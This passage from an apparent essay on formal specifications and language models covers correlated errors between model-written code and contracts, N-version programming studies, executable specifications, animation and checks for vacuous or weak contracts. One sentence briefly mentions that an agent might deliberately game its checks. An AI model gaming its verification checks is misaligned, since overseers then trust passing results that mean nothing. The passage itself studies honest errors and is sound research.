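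Judges also reject good work. A review by other models found that only 4 of GPT-5.2's 54 rejections of translations by the two newer models pointed to real errors. Most of the rest were misjudgements, and in nine cases Lean proved that two statements with different grades were equivalent. One of the two reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5, whose own work was under review, so the figure of 4 may be somewhat low. But when few translations are unfaithful, most rejections will be wrong even if the judge is usually right. Suppose a judge rejects 10 percent of faithful translations and accepts 10 percent of unfaithful ones. If 30 percent of the translations are unfaithful, 79 percent of its rejections are right, but if only 1 percent are unfaithful, that share falls to 8 percent. As models write better specifications, a larger share of the warnings will be false, and people may stop reading them.

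*claimcheck* presents a tool that improves the judge by splitting its work between two models. A model that has just read "sort a list" is biased toward finding that the contract describes sorting. The tool therefore has one model describe the contract in words without seeing the request, and another compare that description with the request.

People are a better standard than models, but they also make mistakes and disagree. Feng and colleagues describe a theorem about real or complex vector spaces whose translation covered only the complex ones. The error stayed in ProofNet, a collection compiled by experts, until other experts corrected it. In the audits by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76 to 91 percent of cases.

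### How to tell whether the programme is working

Higher scores on short, complete problems would not settle whether intent formalization shrinks the intent gap, because those problems don't involve a user. Lahiri's open problems suggest better evidence.

The most important measure is performance on changes to existing systems. Suppose the shop raises its 12 percent discount to 15. A faithful update changes the property that no discount exceeds 12 percent and keeps the property that nobody pays more than the full price, whereas a careless one deletes whichever properties fail. Researchers could collect real changes to software that already has specifications, and count how often the model's update permits the new behaviour and forbids everything else that the old specification forbade. The programme would be succeeding if models did this reliably without an expert's corrections, and failing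 if they did well only on functions written from scratch. A model that reads the existing code may also copy its faults into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines this setting.

The user's effort is just as measurable. If 20 answers expose two misreadings, the user has answered ten questions per defect prevented. TiCoder's approach would look promising if this number fell as models got better at choosing questions, or at least stayed level as programs grew. It would look much less promising if the number rose with program size, which could easily happen because two large programs for the same request differ in many ways that no user cares about. A fair test would compare the approach with what users would otherwise do in the same time, such as trying the program on a few inputs of their own.

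Researchers can also plant ambiguous or contradictory requests and count how often the model asks about them. Recognising 24 of 85 unsettled cases is a low baseline, so progress should be easy to see. A model that asked about everything would also score well, so the count is only meaningful alongside the number of questions per defect.

If the relocation argument is right and specifying only moves the difficulty, teams that use these tools should find about as many defects after release as other teams do, with more of them in the specifications, and should spend as much time reviewing specifications as others spend reviewing code. If the partial-capture view is right, they should find fewer defects in total, even though some will be in the specifications. Testing this takes two comparable groups of teams working on real software for months. The TiCoder study does not provide nearly enough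 evidence to decide between the two views, because its 15 developers worked on benchmark problems and answered questions in a single sitting.

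## Keeping the specification independent of the code

Users who have a language model write a program often have the same model write the specification or the tests. Suppose the model wrongly takes "remove duplicates from a list" to mean keeping one copy of each number. It will probably write both the code and the specification based on that reading, and the verifier will accept the pair. A verifier detects only disagreements between the code and the specification, so it can't detect a correlated error, which is a mistake that both contain.

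### How much a passing check is worth

Suppose a request has one tempting wrong reading, and the code and the specification each follow it with probability p = 0.2. The chance that both follow it, so that the check passes on a misread program, is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between the two misreadings. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. For ρ = 0.5, the chance is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12.

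| How the two came about | Both misread | Check reports a disagreement | Misread programs among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4% | 32% | 6% |
| With correlation 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 14% |
| One copied from the other | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Before the check, there was a 20 percent chance that the program was based on a misreading of the user's request. Passing the check lowers that chance to about 6 percent if the specification is independent of the code, but leaves it unchanged if the specification was copied from the code.

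This weakens the relocation argument. In the table, the specification is as hard to get right as the code, since each is wrong a fifth of the time. Yet an independent specification exposes four out of five programs that misread what the user wants, and one whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the code's exposes two out of five. The drawback is false alarms. When the errors are independent, the specification alone is wrong in 16 percent of cases, and somebody has to work out that the code was right.

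Two writers' errors can be correlated even if neither copies the other. Suppose a third of requests are tricky, and anyone who reads a tricky one misreads it 60 percent of the time, while nobody misreads the others. Each writer then misreads 20 percent of all requests. Two writers who never communicate will both misread 36 percent of the tricky requests, or 12 percent of all requests, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If instead a fifth of requests mislead everybody and the rest mislead nobody, both writers will misread the same 20 percent of requests, just as if one had copied the other.

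### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models, through N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program from the same requirements. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Some engineers also proposed the method as a low-effort way to test programs, by assuming an output was correct whenever two versions agreed. Checking code against a specification likewise assumes that agreement means correctness.

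In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a program they trusted.

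The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been only about 126 such inputs, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

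The shared faults came from the problem itself. One part of the program has to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. One of their programs failed on 231 inputs because of this and another on 37, and the first failed on every input where the second did. Anyone who forgot the same case when writing the specification would have approved both programs.

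Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they had concluded only that independence did not hold for their one program. They found no evidence that the critics had tested for independence in their own experiment. A group led by NASA's David Eckhardt had since tested for it with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, and had also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson doubted that more testing would help, because people who make up test data are likely to make the same mistakes as the programmers.

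One objection, that two versions can fail on the same input with different wrong answers, matters more for specifications than it did for voting. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a usable answer has still failed, which is true of an interceptor. But when one version only checks the other, comparing them exposes the two different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, so the 1,255 inputs probably overstate how many errors a comparison would miss.

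In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same requirements document to coding agents from several companies. The agents generated 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of these 48 never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In 87 of the 158 pairs whose programs came from different agents and had each failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

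The most common mistake was again geometric. One condition is whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't. Any of these programs would verify against a contract that defined the circle in the same way.

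### How often models make the same mistake

People who learned programming in similar ways tend to make similar oversights, and Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, suggests that language models may too. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured this on 224 contest problems with programs from twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain that independent errors would have allowed. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30 percent of that gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt.

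Nogueira and colleagues chose these problems partly because their statements are precise and allow only one correct behaviour. Ambiguous requests therefore can't be the main cause of the shared errors, and ordinary requests would probably lead to more of them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made larger comparisons using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard and 42 percent on the other, compared with 33 and 13 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. So although better models make fewer mistakes, a second model is less likely to expose the ones that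 remain.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. A program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so these rates probably overstate how often two models would write the same faulty program. An ambiguous request is closer to a multiple-choice question because it has only a few plausible readings.

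### Specifications that follow the code

A model that sees the code can also copy its mistakes into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, a study from October 2026, contains a simple example of copying, though the code in it is correct. The task is to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure that grows by a ring at each step, and the program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote the postcondition that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1, which Frama-C, a verifier for C programs, proved at once. When GPT-5.5 also saw the request, it defined the count step by step, as the request does, and Frama-C could not prove that the formula matches this definition. Only the second specification describes what the user asked for. If the programmer had typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, a postcondition copied from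 the code would have verified just as easily.

The study used 1,403 short C programs that people wrote for 500 contest problems, 903 of them faulty. Three models wrote specifications from each problem's statement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct. A faulty program must fail verification against a faithful specification. But a proof can also fail because the specification is wrong or because the proof is too hard for the verifier, so the verifier's verdict alone can't show which specifications are faithful.

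The researchers therefore turned each specification into checks that run with the program, and ran both on up to 40 contest tests. If a specification failed to verify, they counted it as faithful when it rejected more than 40 percent of the program's wrong outputs, and otherwise as wrong. If it verified, they counted it as weak when it accepted at least 60 percent of the wrong outputs and rejected at most 10 percent of the right ones. They classed the remaining verified specifications as misled, meaning the model had described what the faulty code does.

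| Specifications for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Wrong, and fails to verify | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled, and verifies | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak, and verifies | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Could not be classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Not valid in the specification language | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a faithful specification, whichever model wrote it. Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three models, although by only three for DeepSeek-v4-pro.

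The rule that separates misled from weak specifications is doubtful. If the verifier has proved that a program always meets its specification, the program's wrong outputs should meet it too, at least for inputs that the precondition allows. A specification that copies the error exactly would then accept those wrong outputs and be classed as weak under the rule. The researchers' manual check of 150 specifications is better evidence. People judged 48 to be misled, 27 weak and 41 faithful. The automatic method had found 29 faithful, so the true share of faithful specifications may be somewhat above a quarter.

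A verified specification is still evidence that the program is right, but its strength depends on the model that wrote the specification. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 126 of the 500 correct programs (25 percent) and 33 of the 903 faulty ones (4 percent) verified. If half of all programs are faulty, verification raises the chance that a program is correct from 50 to 87 percent. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 15 percent of the correct programs and 9 percent of the faulty ones verified, so verification raises the chance only to 61 percent.

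The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the models might do considerably better in normal use. GPT-5.5 also wrote many specifications that were too complex for the automatic check, and some of its 303 unclassified ones may be faithful. In other ways the study probably understates the problem, because contest statements are clearer than most requests and people wrote the faulty programs. A model that misread a request when writing a program may well misread it again when specifying that program.

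Having the models work out the contract from the request alone before looking at the code raised the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs only from 676 to 680, summed over the three models. Adding up to three rounds of repair, in which the model revises its specification after seeing the verifier's messages, raised the total to 799. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 220 to 291 and DeepSeek-v4-pro from 204 to 257, but GPT-5.5, which did best after the first round, fell from 256 to 251. A failed proof doesn't show whether the specification or the code is at fault, so a revision may bring the specification closer to the faulty code.

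### Tests that follow the code

The same thing can happen when a model judges or tests a program. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) describes a game in which Alice moves first and should win for the inputs 2 and 1. A faulty program answered "Bob". A model that saw both the rules and the code followed the code, concluded that Bob wins, and approved the program. The paper notes that earlier research on test oracles found the same tendency to describe what code does instead of what it should do. It also cites studies in which models made more mistakes in writing tests when the code being tested was faulty.

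The proposed remedy is to hide the code from the model that judges it. A model derives test inputs from the request, the program runs on them, and the model judges whether each output is right for its input. In the game, the model correctly judged that "Bob" contradicts the rules. Across two sets of programming problems and three medium-sized open models, the method improved the score for telling correct programs from faulty ones by up to 39 percent, compared with asking a model to judge the code directly. The method discards inputs that crash the program, since they may be invalid, so it will miss some crashes that are real faults. The model also still sees the program's output, and a plausible wrong answer could mislead it.

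### Four ways to make errors less alike

Among the usual remedies, hiding the code from whoever writes or judges the specification has the most direct evidence, because Tambon and Papadakis compared judging with and without the code. Hiding the code prevents copying from it, but if the same model wrote the program, it can still misread the request the same way both times.

The evidence is weaker for writing the specification before the code, although it sounds like the same remedy. In the October study, this produced only four more faithful specifications, a negligible gain, but the models saw the code in the second step and could still change the contract. The study did not try the stricter arrangement of fixing the contract first and then letting a model that sees the code add only loop invariants. The models do seem to need some access to the code. When they saw only the request and the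 function's signature, 9 percent of their specifications for correct programs verified, compared with 18 percent when they also saw the code.

Writing the specification first also doesn't help if a model then writes the code from it. A misreading in the specification carries over into the code, and the code passes verification because it matches the specification. This is the case in the last row of the first table, where the chance of a misread program that passes is 20 percent. The specification and the code are independent only if each is written from the request and not from the other.

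Using a different model for each part helps somewhat. Nogueira and colleagues found that groups drawn from different models did better than groups from a single model but still fell far short of independence. The precaution takes little effort, though, and even correlated versions can be useful when they vote. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs, and the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of the gain came from outvoting one program that had failed on 10,469 inputs. A group in which two programs shared the mistake about the circle still failed on 419 inputs.

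None of these studies tested examples that a user had supplied, so the evidence for this remedy is indirect. Of the four remedies, only examples add information that the request doesn't contain, and TiCoder's small study suggests that a few well-chosen ones help developers judge code. However, the students and coding agents who wrote the interceptor program all had 15 inputs with correct outputs, and their programs passed 200 tests. Most of the students' programs, and 21 of the 48 from agents, still failed at least one of the million tests. Examples expose a misreading that gives wrong results on most inputs far more easily than a mistake in a rare case.

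A user who can take only one precaution should probably supply examples. A user who can automate the rest can also have a second model write the contract from the request without seeing the code. These precautions are for honest mistakes, and an agent that deliberately games its checks is a different problem.

### Misreadings that survive

Ambiguity in the request can survive all of these remedies, and even carefully written requirements contain some. The document for the interceptor program had been used in an earlier experiment, and Knight and Leveson corrected it before using it in theirs. They believed that ambiguity had caused none of the shared faults. Ron and colleagues, using the same document, found that a program could test an angle either directly or through the angle that completes the full circle. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the document prescribes a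 comparison with limited precision, so their answers differ in borderline cases. Ron and colleagues discovered the ambiguity because programs written with one version of Gemini used a different test from the reference program.

Separate writers can expose an ambiguity, but only if they read the request differently. The shopkeeper who asks to "remove duplicates" wants only the customers who ordered once, and few models are likely to read the request that way. One model could write the contract first, another could write the code without seeing it, and a third could compare the two with the request. All three would probably take the request to mean keeping one copy of each number. For this shopkeeper, the chance of a misreading is close to 100 percent, whatever the average over all users, and using separate writers makes almost no difference.

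An example from the shopkeeper would settle which reading is right, but only if the example contains a repeat. The input [4,1,2] with the output [4,1,2] fits both readings. People choose examples they think are typical, and they can't choose one to answer a question they haven't thought of. The owner of the shop with the discounts might supply 20 baskets and their correct prices without including one where a gift card brings the total to 100 euros.

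## Running a specification to see what it allows

A tool can generate examples from the specification instead of asking the owner for them. The owner then judges outputs they might never have thought of. This works before any code exists, and the owner doesn't have to read a formula.

### Five results where the user wanted one

GPT-4's contract for the shared elements of two arrays, which expert reviewers had labelled strong, requires only that every element of the result occur in both arrays and that none occur twice. This Python program runs the same conditions on every list of up to three numbers between 1 and 4, which makes 85 candidates:

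```
from itertools import product

a, b = [1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4]
for n in range(4):
    for r in product([1, 2, 3, 4], repeat=n):
        if all(x in a and x in b for x in r) and len(set(r)) == n:
            print(list(r))
```

Running the specification prints five lists: [], [2], [3], [2,3] and [3,2]. Anyone who wants all the shared elements can see at a glance that the first three are wrong, even without knowing Dafny. The error is much harder to find by reading the contract, where it is a single symbol. Yang and colleagues warn that even experts may overlook subtle errors when they judge specifications by reading them. The contract uses "implies", which requires only that every element of the result be in both arrays. Changing it to "if and only if" also requires every element in both arrays to be in the result, which leaves only [2,3] and [3,2].

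These two raise the question of whether order matters, which the user never answered. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, accepts either order in his version of the example. A shopkeeper listing the customers who ordered in both May and June would agree if the list is for a mailing, but not if the earliest customers should come first.

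Running a finished program would not have raised this question. The program would return [2,3], the user would approve it, and nobody would learn that another program might return [3,2]. So running a specification can reveal more than running code, but only where the specification allows more than one result. The shop's discount table gives one price for each situation, so trying baskets on the table reveals nothing that trying them on the code wouldn't.

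Lahiri found a similar fault in another contract labelled strong, which was meant to specify the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference. For [1,4,6] it permits the correct answer, 5, but also 6, 7 and every larger number. A tool can't print them all, but the first three are enough to show the fault.

The input has to be small, because the number of permitted outputs grows quickly. The original contract permits 65 lists if the arrays share four elements and almost ten million if they share ten. The input also has to reveal the fault. For [1,2] and [3,4], which share nothing, the faulty contract permits only the empty list, which is the right answer.

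### Should a specification be something one can run?

Hayes and Jones (1989), in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, warned against limiting specification languages to what a machine can execute. They conceded that it is hard to relate a specification to people's understanding of the requirements, but wanted to solve this in other ways. Of their arguments, the one that has held up best is about requirements that allow several results. An executable specification may produce only one of these, and programmers may then think that result is required.

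Their example is sorting records when some have the same key, such as purchases with the same date. Either of two such purchases may come first. But if the specification is itself a sorting program, it always puts a particular one first, and an equally good program that puts the other first appears to be wrong. Amazon's engineers had to loosen ShardStore's reference model for much the same reason.

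Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, replied by rewriting their examples in a logic language. A specification in such a language describes a relation between inputs and outputs, and the machine searches for every output that fits. For the records (2,b), (2,c) and (1,a), his sorting specification returns both orders it permits.

Fuchs's best example is a specification that Hayes and Jones had used to argue against executable specifications. It describes how a set of deletions and additions turns an old file into a new one. Fuchs's version also runs backwards, so it can take the two files and return the changes. Suppose the old file contains the same line twice and the new file contains it once. Hayes and Jones had observed that either line could have been deleted, which gives two answers. Fuchs points out that the specification permits three more, all of which delete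 both lines and then add one back in a different place. Hardly anyone comparing two files wants those answers. The specification fails to require as few changes as possible, and a list of the permitted answers makes this omission easy to see.

Fuchs wanted to run specifications mainly because no formal method can check whether a specification matches an informal requirement. That leaves inspection, reasoning and execution as ways to check, and he didn't want to give up any of them.

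For small cases, solvers have since settled much of the dispute in his favour. His sorting specification tries rearrangements of the input until one is in order, and ten different numbers have 3,628,800 rearrangements. A constraint solver need not try them all, because it can abandon a partial list as soon as it breaks a condition. In *Formal Model-Based Constraint Solving and Document Generation*, Leuschel (2016) credits progress in constraint solving with making high-level specifications executable. ProB, a tool his group develops, can now run most specifications written in B, a language based on set theory. The main exceptions involve infinite sets.

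Solvers have also made one of Fuchs's objections outdated. Hayes and Jones had specified a square root of x as any number within 0.01 of a real number r whose square is x. Fuchs complained that this formula could not be used to test a proposed answer, but a modern solver for real arithmetic can use it that way. Among numbers with two decimal places, it would accept 1.41 and 1.42 for x = 2. It would also accept -1.41 and -1.42, because the formula, as Fuchs reprints it, does not require r to be positive.

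Hayes and Jones are still right on two points. A run covers only one input, whereas a proof covers them all, as Fuchs accepted. And no tool can run every specification, since some describe problems no program can solve, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. People therefore write in a language that can express more than a machine can execute, and run what they can on small cases. This avoids the limit on expressiveness that Hayes and Jones feared, but users of B have found that models written for proofs are often hard to run, and that models written to be run are often hard to prove anything about.

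### Stepping through a model

One can animate a model of a system that changes over time, which means stepping through it from state to state, since such a system has no single output to list. *Tool-Assisted Multi-Facet Analysis of Formal Specifications (Using Alelier-B and ProB)* (2009) describes how ProB does this. The tool starts from an initial state, works out which operations are possible there, computes the state that follows from one of them, and repeats. The operation is chosen by the user or at random.

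Take a model of the shop's orders that records only whether the customer has paid and whether the parcel has left. It has three operations:

- **Pay** is possible if the order is unpaid.
- **Ship** is possible if the order is paid and the parcel hasn't left.
- **Cancel** is possible if the order is paid, and it returns the money.

The owner agreed to each of these beforehand, and now clicks through one order:

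| Operation chosen | Paid | Shipped | Possible next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | No | No | Pay |
| Pay | Yes | No | Ship, cancel |
| Ship | Yes | Yes | Cancel |
| Cancel | No | Yes | Pay |

After three clicks, the customer has both the goods and the money. The owner could recognise that something had gone wrong without having to come up with the rule that nobody should end up with both.

Running a specification matters most for people who know the business but not the notation. In his slides *The ProB Validation Tool* (2010), Leuschel argues that managers and domain experts need to understand formal models, and he uses several rows of Braille to show how such models look to them. According to *Concurrent Development of Model and Implementation* (2011), animation should help avoid misunderstandings that arise when requirements exist only in ordinary language, and remove simple errors before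 a more demanding search for the rest.

A recorded animation is still useful after the model changes. If the owner decides that customers can cancel only before the parcel leaves, replaying the three steps should fail at the last one. Gruteser, Leuschel and colleagues (2026), in *Animation, Verification and Visualisation of Prolog Transition Systems with ProB*, describe more reliable replay as one of ProB's recent improvements, along with simulations that gather statistics over many runs. *Validation Obligations* (2021) builds on such techniques to determine how a change in the requirements affects a model, so that the important requirements keep holding.

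### Asking for a counterexample

In an animation, a fault appears only if somebody picks the steps that lead to it. The owner might pay and cancel, find that everything works, and stop testing. If the owner can state the rule, a tool can search for steps that break it.

TLC, the model checker for TLA+, would report that the rule "every shipped order is paid for" fails, and would print the steps pay, ship and cancel. Users can also get an example of ordinary behaviour by having TLC check a claim they know is false. If they claim that no order is ever cancelled, TLC prints steps that lead to a cancellation.

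The Alloy Analyzer, which Daniel Jackson and his colleagues developed at MIT, lets users ask directly for an example that fits a model or a counterexample to a claim about it. The Analyzer translates the request into a large logical formula, runs a solver to look for a solution, and draws the solution as a diagram. One useful request is for a case that one version of a specification allows and another forbids. For the two versions of the common-elements contract, a tool of this kind could return the inputs [1] and [1] with the output [], which the "implies" version allows and the "if and only if" version forbids.

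Both tools need limits on what they search. The user tells Alloy how many objects of each kind to consider, for example at most three customers and three orders, and typically gives TLC a configuration with a few servers. If the search finds no violation, a larger case may still break the rule.

### Why small cases are often enough

Jackson justifies these limits with the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most faults show up in some small example. The faulty common-elements contract fits this hypothesis, because lists with a single number are enough to expose the fault.

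It helps to try all the small inputs instead of a few medium-sized ones. Suppose the corrected contract lacked the condition that no element occurs twice, and a tool listed only outputs of up to two numbers. For the inputs [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], it would still print exactly [2,3] and [3,2], so nobody would notice the missing condition. For the inputs [1] and [1], it would print [1] and [1,1], and the repeated 1 would reveal the omission.

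Alexandr Andoni and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2003 on Java data structures, including some from Java's standard library. They seeded the code with small faults and ran it on every input up to a given size. Small inputs caught almost all the faults. Data structures are a favourable case, though, because their code usually handles the thousandth element the same way as the third.

In a 2014 study, Ding Yuan and colleagues sampled 198 failures that users had reported in five distributed systems, including the databases Cassandra and Redis, and found that 98 percent could be reproduced with three machines or fewer. This supports checking designs with only a few servers. But developers had already diagnosed these failures, and failures that need many machines are harder to diagnose, so the sample may underrepresent them.

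The hypothesis is about the number of objects, not the number of steps. A search limited to ten steps would have missed the 35-step bug in Amazon's DynamoDB. The hypothesis also fails when a size limit is part of the problem. The bug Claude found in an image decoder needed an input of about 64 MB, and a model that allows files of at most three bytes has no equivalent.

### Errors in a railway standard

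The clearest industrial case comes from the European Train Control System. A proposed extension, hybrid level 3, divides a section of track into virtual subsections so that several trains can occupy it at once. Software works out which subsections are free, partly from the positions that the trains report. Engineers wrote the rules for this as a B model. Instead of translating the model into a program, they connected ProB to equipment from the railway supplier Thales and ran the model itself. In a field demonstration, the model managed the subsections for real trains.

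The engineers report that through this work they found more than 40 issues in the document that set out the principles of hybrid level 3, and that the official version now contains the corrections. When the system behaved suspiciously, they replayed the recorded run in the animator, changed the model, and replayed the run again to see whether the problem was gone.

This is good evidence that running a model can expose errors in requirements that specialists have written with care. It is weaker evidence for animation itself, because the engineers counted the issues themselves, and nobody measured how many a careful reader would have found or how many surfaced just because writing a model forces people to make decisions. Another team modelled the same system, played through scenarios from the document, and found inconsistencies, though some may have been in the team's understanding rather than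 in the document. A third team discovered an ambiguity in the rules for the subsections when its proofs failed. So trying to prove something also exposes such errors, as it did for seL4, but proving takes much more training than watching an animation.

### What nobody sees on the screen

Suppose the owner corrects the order model so that customers can cancel only before the parcel leaves. Every sequence of steps now looks sensible. But a customer who sends a parcel back can't get a refund, because the model has no operation for returns. An animation displays only the operations in the model, so the owner will discover the omission only by looking for a returns button and not finding one. The reasons Leuschel's slides give for validating models in several ways include that missing functionality is easy to overlook and that even models that have been proved correct contain mistakes.

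Specifications that are too strong cause the same trouble. For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the corrected common-elements contract permits only [2]. A user who wanted [2,2], because the number of repeats matters, sees one plausible answer and has to notice that another is missing, which is much harder than spotting the empty list among five answers. TiCoder avoids this by showing the user [2,2], provided that one of its candidate programs returns that list.

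Users can partly remedy this by writing down what they expect before they look. They can choose an input, note every answer they would accept, and compare their notes with the tool's list. For an order system, they can write a few short stories, such as "the customer pays, receives the parcel, sends it back and gets the money", and try to play each one. The owner would find that the specification doesn't allow the third step and know what to add. The railway team used the same method when it played the scenarios from the document, with the advantage that specialists had already written them. A new shop has no such document, and an owner who has never had a parcel returned may not think to write that story.

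## Testing whether a specification is empty, too weak or too strong

Running a specification exposes only the faults that somebody recognises, but tools can do part of the checking. It makes sense to start with checks that need only the contract, then check it against known answers, and compare it with a second contract only if a trustworthy one exists.

### Is the contract empty?

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, look for vacuous contracts by having Verus try to prove two statements:

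- The precondition is false for every input.
- The postcondition is true for every input and output.

If either proof succeeds, the contract is empty. These proofs need no tests and no program.

A still quicker check reads only the contract's text. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) describes a tool that warns when no postcondition depends on the input, or when the postconditions leave some or all of the output unconstrained. It flags a sorting contract that requires only an ordered output, because that condition never mentions the input. The tool's warnings led the researchers to five faults in three real verified systems. In a verified encryption library from AWS, the contracts covered only part of a complicated result, so a program that returned a single zero byte for every message would also have passed verification. The library's code appeared to be correct, but the proof would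 not have caught a later change that broke it.

In January 2022, Notional Finance found that attackers could have spent the same money twice through its verified smart contract, a program that handles money on a blockchain. Part of the specification was vacuous, and reviewers had missed this.

Many bad contracts pass both checks, though. The "maximum" contract from Vempaty and colleagues, which requires only a non-negative result, isn't vacuous, because it accepts every list as input and rejects -1 as a result. If it also required the result to be at least as large as the first number, it would depend on the input too, but a program that returns 5 for [5,3,7] would still satisfy it.

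Vempaty and colleagues also measured how often verified programs have any specification. They rebuilt a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on the HumanEval exercises, and Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the 1,640 programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, 3.4 percent had one that did not refer to a predicate or function from the accompanying specification, and 1.9 percent had one that did.

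The 98 percent of proofs that the count treats as failures may still have value, because Dafny proved that the programs terminate and never read outside an array. Of all the programs, 92.6 percent also passed HumanEval's basic tests. Postconditions are often missing because the method's prompt contains an example without one, which the model imitated as it was supposed to. The example lists expected results in `expect` statements instead, which Dafny assumes when it verifies a program and checks only when the program runs. The count is also imperfect, since it rejects a complete postcondition written in the program itself but would accept the non-negative "maximum", whose condition is named MaxCorrect. Still, the gap shows that a 99 percent acceptance rate can occur when few of the programs state a result to prove.

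### Known answers and altered ones

The next check needs a few inputs with known correct outputs. Lahiri's 2024 tool replaces the body of a Dafny function with an instruction to return the known output, and Dafny then checks whether the contract holds. If it doesn't, the contract is probably too strong or describes something else. The tool also alters the output in up to five ways, and the contract should fail each time. The contract's score is the share of altered outputs it rejects.

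The tool alters a whole number by adding or subtracting a random number from 1 to 10. The correct maximum of [5,3,7] is 7, so the altered results lie between -3 and 17. The contract that requires a non-negative number rejects only three of these 20 possible results (-3, -2 and -1), so its expected score is 15 percent and it is too weak for this list. It is also too strong for [-5,-3], because it rejects the correct maximum, -3.

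Tests with known answers can also expose a misreading, if whoever wrote them had the right reading in mind. GPT-4's Dafny contract for "remove duplicates" kept one copy of each number, and the check rejected it because the tests were written for the other reading, in which every repeated number is removed entirely.

The choice of alterations matters as much as the choice of answers. Wang and colleagues describe a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. Its contract requires the result to be as short as the shortest list but doesn't require it to come from the collection, so for the collection [1,2] and [3], it permits [9]. Lahiri's tool alters a list by dropping or inserting an element, which always changes the length. The faulty contract would reject every such list and get a perfect score, whereas replacing the 3 with a 9 would expose the fault.

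Altering a known answer can also produce another correct answer. Suppose a function may return any position of 7 in [7,3,7], and the known answer is position 0. Adding 2 gives position 2, which is also correct. A faithful contract accepts position 2 and loses points for doing so.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, apply the method on a much larger scale, to 1,006 contest problems with contracts in Verus. To get convincing wrong outputs, they had a model write plausible but faulty programs, used a tool to make small changes to correct programs, and altered outputs directly. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs. Their tool, Post2Exe, translates a postcondition into a Rust program and runs it on these cases. It could translate 85 percent of the postconditions, and people reviewed the rest.

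This process exposed 60 postconditions that were too weak, about 6 percent of the benchmark, although experts had reviewed the contracts. One function returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or -1 twice if the number is missing. Its contract accepted [-9,-8] because no condition required each result to be either -1 or non-negative. GPT-5.5 wrote contracts that passed the same kind of testing for 57 percent of the problems, but it solved 97.5 percent of them in Rust.

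If a verified program already exists, a tool can alter the program or its contract instead of the outputs. *MutDafny* (2025), which uses the common-elements contract as its example, describes planting an error in the code. If the code still verifies, that suggests the contract is too weak. Goldweber and colleagues alter the contract. Suppose a sorting program drops repeated numbers, and its contract requires only that each number in the output be less than or equal to the next. The tool changes "less than or equal to" to "less than", and the program still verifies. This shows the developer that the program never returns the same number twice, which is wrong for [2,2]. An altered version that still verifies does not always indicate a fault, because a developer may deliberately write a contract that requires less than the code provides.

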